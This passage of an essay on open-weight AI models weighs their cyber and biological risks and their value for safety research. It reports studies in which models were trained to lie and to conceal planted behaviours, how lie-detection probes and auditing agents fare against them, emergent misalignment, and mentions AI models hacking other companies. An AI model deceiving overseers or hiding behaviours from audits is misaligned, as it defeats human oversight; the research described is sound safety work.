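The test can also miss risk that builds up as companies publish one model after another. Once GLM-5.3 is public, a model of similar ability such as Muse Spark Open probably adds little risk, and a slightly better one adds only slightly more, so each release can pass. Meta's safety frameworks have the same problem because they compare each new model with those already available.

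The best-known allegation about Llama itself came in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutions under the People's Liberation Army's leading research academy, had adapted an early Llama model for military use. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version on about 100,000 military dialogue records to make ChatBIT, a tool for handling intelligence and answering questions from the military. They said it beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and that a single outdated model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI.

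The test largely supports Meta, though the company had every reason to play the matter down. The researchers' paper dates from June 2024. Alibaba had published a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model nine months earlier, and other Chinese companies had published theirs, so without Llama the team could have switched to a Chinese model and built much the same tool. The case is better evidence about how well licences work, since Meta's ban on military use did not stop the researchers.

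### Whether wide access favours defenders

Zuckerberg argued in his August 2026 essay that if only one person had a superhuman hacking system, that person could break into almost anything. If everyone had one, he wrote, people would use it to find and repair flaws everywhere, and defenders would usually have more computing power to run it than attackers. He compared this with open-source software, which he considers more secure because more people can inspect and fix it.

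He also pointed to Hugging Face, which had used open models while handling a security incident. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies the model as GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told the outlet that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, but a critic in the same article calls this overstated. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* makes the more modest claim that open models give ordinary defenders the same class of tools available to attackers.

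All of this depends on repairs arriving before attacks. Firefox now ships updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to turn a published fix into an attack, so a published fix helps attackers until users install it. Zuckerberg partly addresses this problem by calling for AI companies to give governments unfinished versions of new models, which would let governments secure critical systems early. He accepts that governments may need "some period of advantage". Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for the same reason, to give defenders a head start.

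In early autumn, Lambert made the bolder claim that the world would have been more or less "fine" if Mythos had come out with open weights in April. Lambert thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a sudden break. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month and little had visibly changed. Critics had predicted much worse. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

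A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (30 October 2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability.

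The autumn's figures fit Lambert's idea of an acceleration. By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

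These figures don't show how much open weights contributed. Many of the discoveries came from defenders using closed models, and Anthropic's partners alone had found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview. Zuckerberg's argument also depends on someone fixing the flaws defenders find, and fixes are coming slowly. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

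The aftermath of GLM-5.3 is also a poor test of Lambert's claim about April, because selected defenders had been working with Mythos Preview for more than four months when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Publishing Mythos itself would have given attackers the same tool on the same day as defenders. The worst predictions about open weights have not come true so far, but the defenders' head start may be part of the reason.

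Almost everyone in this dispute has money or a cause at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models, and limits on open weights would spare them a cheaper competitor. At the developers' advertised prices, a task that both models solved reliably in AISI's tests cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI permanently require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models, while Z.ai chose a temporary restriction. On the other side, Meta gains when developers build on its models, and Hugging Face's business depends on hosting open ones. AISI sells no product, which is a good reason to rely on its measurements of ability, but no equally neutral body has measured the harm.

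### Why biology is a harder case

Even if wide access to open-weight models eventually favours defenders in computing, it may not do so in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines within days, but protecting people against a new pathogen requires developing, testing, manufacturing and delivering a vaccine or drug, which some people will not take.

Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious harm with them, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier to police than knowledge, and speed up the approval of new treatments. He writes that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to emerge. A company can change a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published a model's weights, it can change only its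 next release. The historical record is also more reassuring about how often such attacks happen than about how bad one could be.

There is little direct evidence on biological risk. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND published an experiment in which teams planned a fictional biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The two groups' plans were about equally viable. This comparison is the right one for assessing marginal risk, but the models tested are now about three years old. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects in April 2026, Lambert described biological risk as more hypothetical than the risk to computer systems. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. That finding doesn't establish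 whether GLM-5.2's answers would help anyone carry out an attack.

### Removing dangerous training data

Some developers have tried to leave the most dangerous knowledge out of the models they publish. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

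The filtering therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Before the weights came out in early November, Ament and colleagues thought K3.1 Pro might still be stronger than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work they tested. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, and a developer can't remove that skill without ruining the product.

Filtering training data may work better in biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that small models trained without this material resisted considerable later efforts to teach it. But the models could still use the information when somebody supplied it in a prompt, so filtering is a partial defence.

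### Whether Meta made it happen sooner

All the open-weight models in these 2026 hacking tests came from Chinese companies. Llama's share of use had been falling for well over a year by then, and Meta released no major open-weight language model between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Glimmer in August 2026. Open-weight models still kept improving and AISI's estimate of the lag fell, which shows that the spread of these capabilities no longer depended on Meta.

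The best evidence on whether Meta sped up the arrival of open models comes from developers who were already at work when Llama appeared. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, began training its 40-billion-parameter Falcon model in December 2022, two months before Meta announced Llama, and published the weights in May 2023. The same month, the American start-up MosaicML published a 7-billion-parameter model that it said matched the Llama model of the same size. On this evidence, without Meta, comparable open models would have arrived about three months later than Llama did.

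The effect of releasing Llama 3.1 405B is harder to judge. Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2, which it considered roughly as good, one day after Meta's release, and DeepSeek-V3 followed in December 2024. Those dates suggest that Meta's release made little difference. But either company might have been slower without Llama, because former Llama researchers had helped found Mistral and DeepSeek had started from Llama's design.

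Llama also attracted programmers who built tools that its rivals later used. An early lead could have grown as developers built on each other's work, or vanished once Chinese companies had the staff and chips to proceed alone. A delay of a few months in 2023 would have held back models that Kapoor and colleagues thought added little hacking risk. The delay would have mattered much more if it had also held back GLM-5.3, because defenders would have had more time to fix their systems.

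## What the evidence shows about safety research and the concentration of power

Keeping Llama closed might have delayed some dangerous capabilities, but it would also have delayed safety research that used its weights. The evidence that open weights help such research is fairly good, though it supports open weights in general more than Llama in particular. The evidence that open weights spread power is more mixed.

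### What researchers can do with weights

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on the company's servers, but researchers who have a model's weights can also read its activations, the numbers it computes between taking in text and choosing the next token. These can contain information that never appears in the answer. Researchers can also retrain the model in ways a company might forbid, such as training it to lie. Other people can later repeat the experiment on the same model, whereas a company may change or retire a closed model.

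### Detecting lies in Llama and other models

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British safety group, tested a linear probe as a lie detector on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe multiplies each activation at one layer by a fixed number and adds up the results. A high total means the model is probably lying. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary answers. They reported that it then caught 96% of lies in a role-playing test.

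In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at AISI. They could match the 96% detection rate only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold using scores for single tokens, but the probe judges an answer by its average score. When they corrected the threshold, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. They could check the result without anyone's permission because the code and Llama's weights were public.

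Cooney and colleagues also tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four tended to work better on more capable models. But on models the team had trained to lie, the Apollo-style probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

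The team built these models, which were trained to lie, from Qwen models, partly because Llama's reports about itself are unreliable. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden habits that nobody had trained into it, it falsely said it had them 17.5% to 20% of the time. Two Qwen models did so 0% to 2.5% of the time.

In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues at BRAC University in Dhaka had models play honest and deceptive characters, then used the difference between the two sets of activations to detect lies. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, the new detector averaged 0.92 across several kinds of lie, while ordinary probes averaged 0.73 on kinds of lie they had not been trained on.

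The new detector also beat ordinary probes on a Mistral model and a Gemma model, but on Qwen it scored 0.45, worse than guessing. If a method can work on one open-weight model and fail on another of similar size, its success on Llama is weak evidence that it will work on closed models. Cooney and colleagues cite only one closed-model result, in which Anthropic researchers found that probes like Apollo's did poorly on their company's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

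### Finding planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used Llama to compare sets of tools for uncovering hidden behaviours in a model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained each version not to disclose its behaviour. An AI agent then investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

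The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had a second AI write many fragments of text, which the model under test continued outside the chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's activations did less well. On the versions that were hardest to investigate, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The agent did best without looking inside the model, but the study still needed more access than a normal paid service provides. The researchers had to retrain Llama dozens of times, and chat services generally don't offer plain-text continuation. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has stronger models, but they could not have released altered versions of Claude without giving away its weights. With Llama, they could publish all 56 altered versions, and Cooney and colleagues adapted some of the designs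 within months.

Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions built on a smaller Qwen model, so Llama was convenient but probably not essential. They warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. The same success rates may therefore not hold for a closed model that developed an unwanted behaviour by accident.

### A discovery made in a closed model

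Research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones, depended on Llama even less. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o, a closed model, on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

Follow-up studies have relied heavily on open-weight models, because this research involves retraining many models and often examining their internals. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets using the same procedure. They found that models with similar overall rates of bad answers could differ widely in the kind of bad behaviour they showed, such as deception or dangerous advice. Llama 3.1 70B was one of two models they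 used to score the answers.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, showed that researchers can partly predict emergent misalignment before training. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. Prompts closer to the average tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers needed access to the models' activations and the ability to retrain them, but they used Qwen, Gemma and Olmo models rather than Meta's Llama. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used other developers' models in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuning Qwen and Microsoft's Phi-4 even though one co-author was at Meta.

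The original result came from GPT-4o, so the effect is not limited to open-weight models. Its size is less certain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but that this depended largely on the length of the training answers.

### When privileged access would be enough

Most of these experiments did not strictly require public weights. A closed developer could let chosen outsiders read activations and fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers. Al Zami and colleagues read activations remotely through the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American service that hosts large open-weight models for researchers. A company could build a similar service for a closed model. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that technical, physical and legal safeguards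 could limit the security risks of such access.

The main advantage of privileged access is that it would let researchers study the strongest models, where results matter most. Llama 3.3 70B is now a weak model. Cooney and colleagues point out that it ranks below a Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters.

The drawback is that the company decides who gets access, what they may try and when they have to stop. OpenAI staff, for instance, examined the internals of OpenAI's models and linked emergent misalignment to features of a "misaligned persona". Li and colleagues dispute explanations of that kind, but they had to base their case on other developers' models. Outsiders can't fully check a company's findings about its own model unless the company lets them.

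Researchers could therefore do most of this work with public weights for models somewhat behind the best and privileged access to the strongest. They had fewer good alternatives to Meta's models in 2023 and 2024, but by 2026 several developers were publishing suitable models, so the work no longer depended on Meta.

### Zuckerberg's case for a balance of power

Zuckerberg made his fullest argument about power in his August 2026 essay. It has four steps:

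1. People's values conflict, so no technical method can align one system with everybody's values at once.
2. A single dominant superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would have to favour some people's values over others'.
3. People and institutions with competing interests already keep one another in check. The safest course is therefore to give as many people as possible superintelligent agents, each aligned with its user's goals.
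4. Several AI companies whose models have different values would provide a further check.

He illustrates this with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

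The first step is hard to dispute, but it doesn't rule out a single system. Courts and legislatures serve people who disagree by following agreed procedures, and an AI might do the same. The argument also supports wide access to AI more than open weights. Much of the essay describes a service in which Meta would run agents for billions of people. A promised private mode would stop Meta from seeing users' information, but Meta would still control the model. Only people who hold the weights can keep using a model after its developer stops offering it, and Meta has kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed.

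Zuckerberg accepts that he should not be the sole decision-maker. He writes that Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. This would be a real limit on management, although Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect those directors.

Hardware is another obstacle. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialised equipment and cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. Muse Spark Open can run on two expensive desktop computers, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and training the next model takes far more hardware than that. In Longpre and colleagues' data, the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters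 in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so most downloaded models are still small.

### Whether anyone would control the systems

A balance of power between users doesn't ensure that humans control the systems they use. Zuckerberg tries to connect the two by arguing that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise their agents, companies will have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals' interests. But people can trust a product with a flaw they can't see. Even the AuditBench agent, which was looking for hidden behaviour, missed it in almost two-thirds of runs when it had only ordinary chat. Millions of agents running on the same model could also share the same flaw, which would make them poor checks on one another.

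Zuckerberg concedes that an AI able to improve itself could upset the balance. He writes that it might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. A system with that advantage and about 1% of the world's computing power would match everyone else combined, unless the others made the same improvement. He suggests that several labs might reach this stage at around the same time, and that people should direct the significant majority of computing power towards their own goals. But nobody can guarantee that the labs will get there together, and controlling a majority of computing power would not be enough if a system with 1% could outweigh it.

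Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported two quite different replies to the essay. One came from Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit. He pointed to at least three recent cases of AI models, including one of Meta's, hacking other companies, and asked why Meta thought that it or anyone else could control something far more capable. Aguirre wants governments to pause advanced AI development and steer it towards controllable tools. He objects to building superintelligence at all, so distributing it more evenly would not satisfy him.

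Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, including for protecting voting and benefits systems from AI hackers. But he said only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI designed by Meta, even if it were fully open. He wants as much competition among independent developers as possible.

### How concentrated open models are

The best long-term evidence on that point comes from Longpre and colleagues, who analysed 851,000 models of all kinds on Hugging Face, with 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. Unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17% in the period up to 2022 to 39% in 2025, while the share of all companies fell from 69% to 37%. Among models created in the year to August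 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%.

This fits the claim that open weights spread power, but Llama was probably not the main cause. The shift began in late 2022, before Llama existed, with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that hobbyists could adapt. Many of the new developers adapt or repackage models that larger organisations trained, so they still depend on others to publish new models.

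People also know less about the models they download. Models with available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but about 39% in 2025. Without the data, outsiders can't easily check what a model learned from, and they can't rebuild it if its developer stops publishing.

Longpre and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of producers' squared market shares. It is close to 0 when many small producers share a market and 1 when one producer has all of it. In their data, the index fell as the American companies lost market share, then began to rise again in 2025 as Chinese developers grew.

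Lambert and Brand's shares of new derivative models for February 2026 show how concentrated an open market can be. Qwen had 69% and Llama 11%, which together contribute:

0.69² + 0.11² = 0.4761 + 0.0121 ≈ 0.49

The remaining 20% would add almost nothing to the index if many developers shared it, and 0.04 if one developer had it all, so the full index was between 0.49 and 0.53. A market split equally between two producers would score 0.50. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 0.18.

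A large share of the market for open-weight models gives a company less power than the same share of the market for closed models. Alibaba can't cut off people who already have Qwen's weights or charge them more. It can stop publishing new models, though, and any flaws in Qwen may pass into the thousands of models that people build from it.

Open models are also the smaller part of the AI market. Longpre and colleagues cite research that attributes 80% of usage and 95% of revenue to closed models, so closed developers would still receive most of the money even if open-model downloads were spread evenly among developers.
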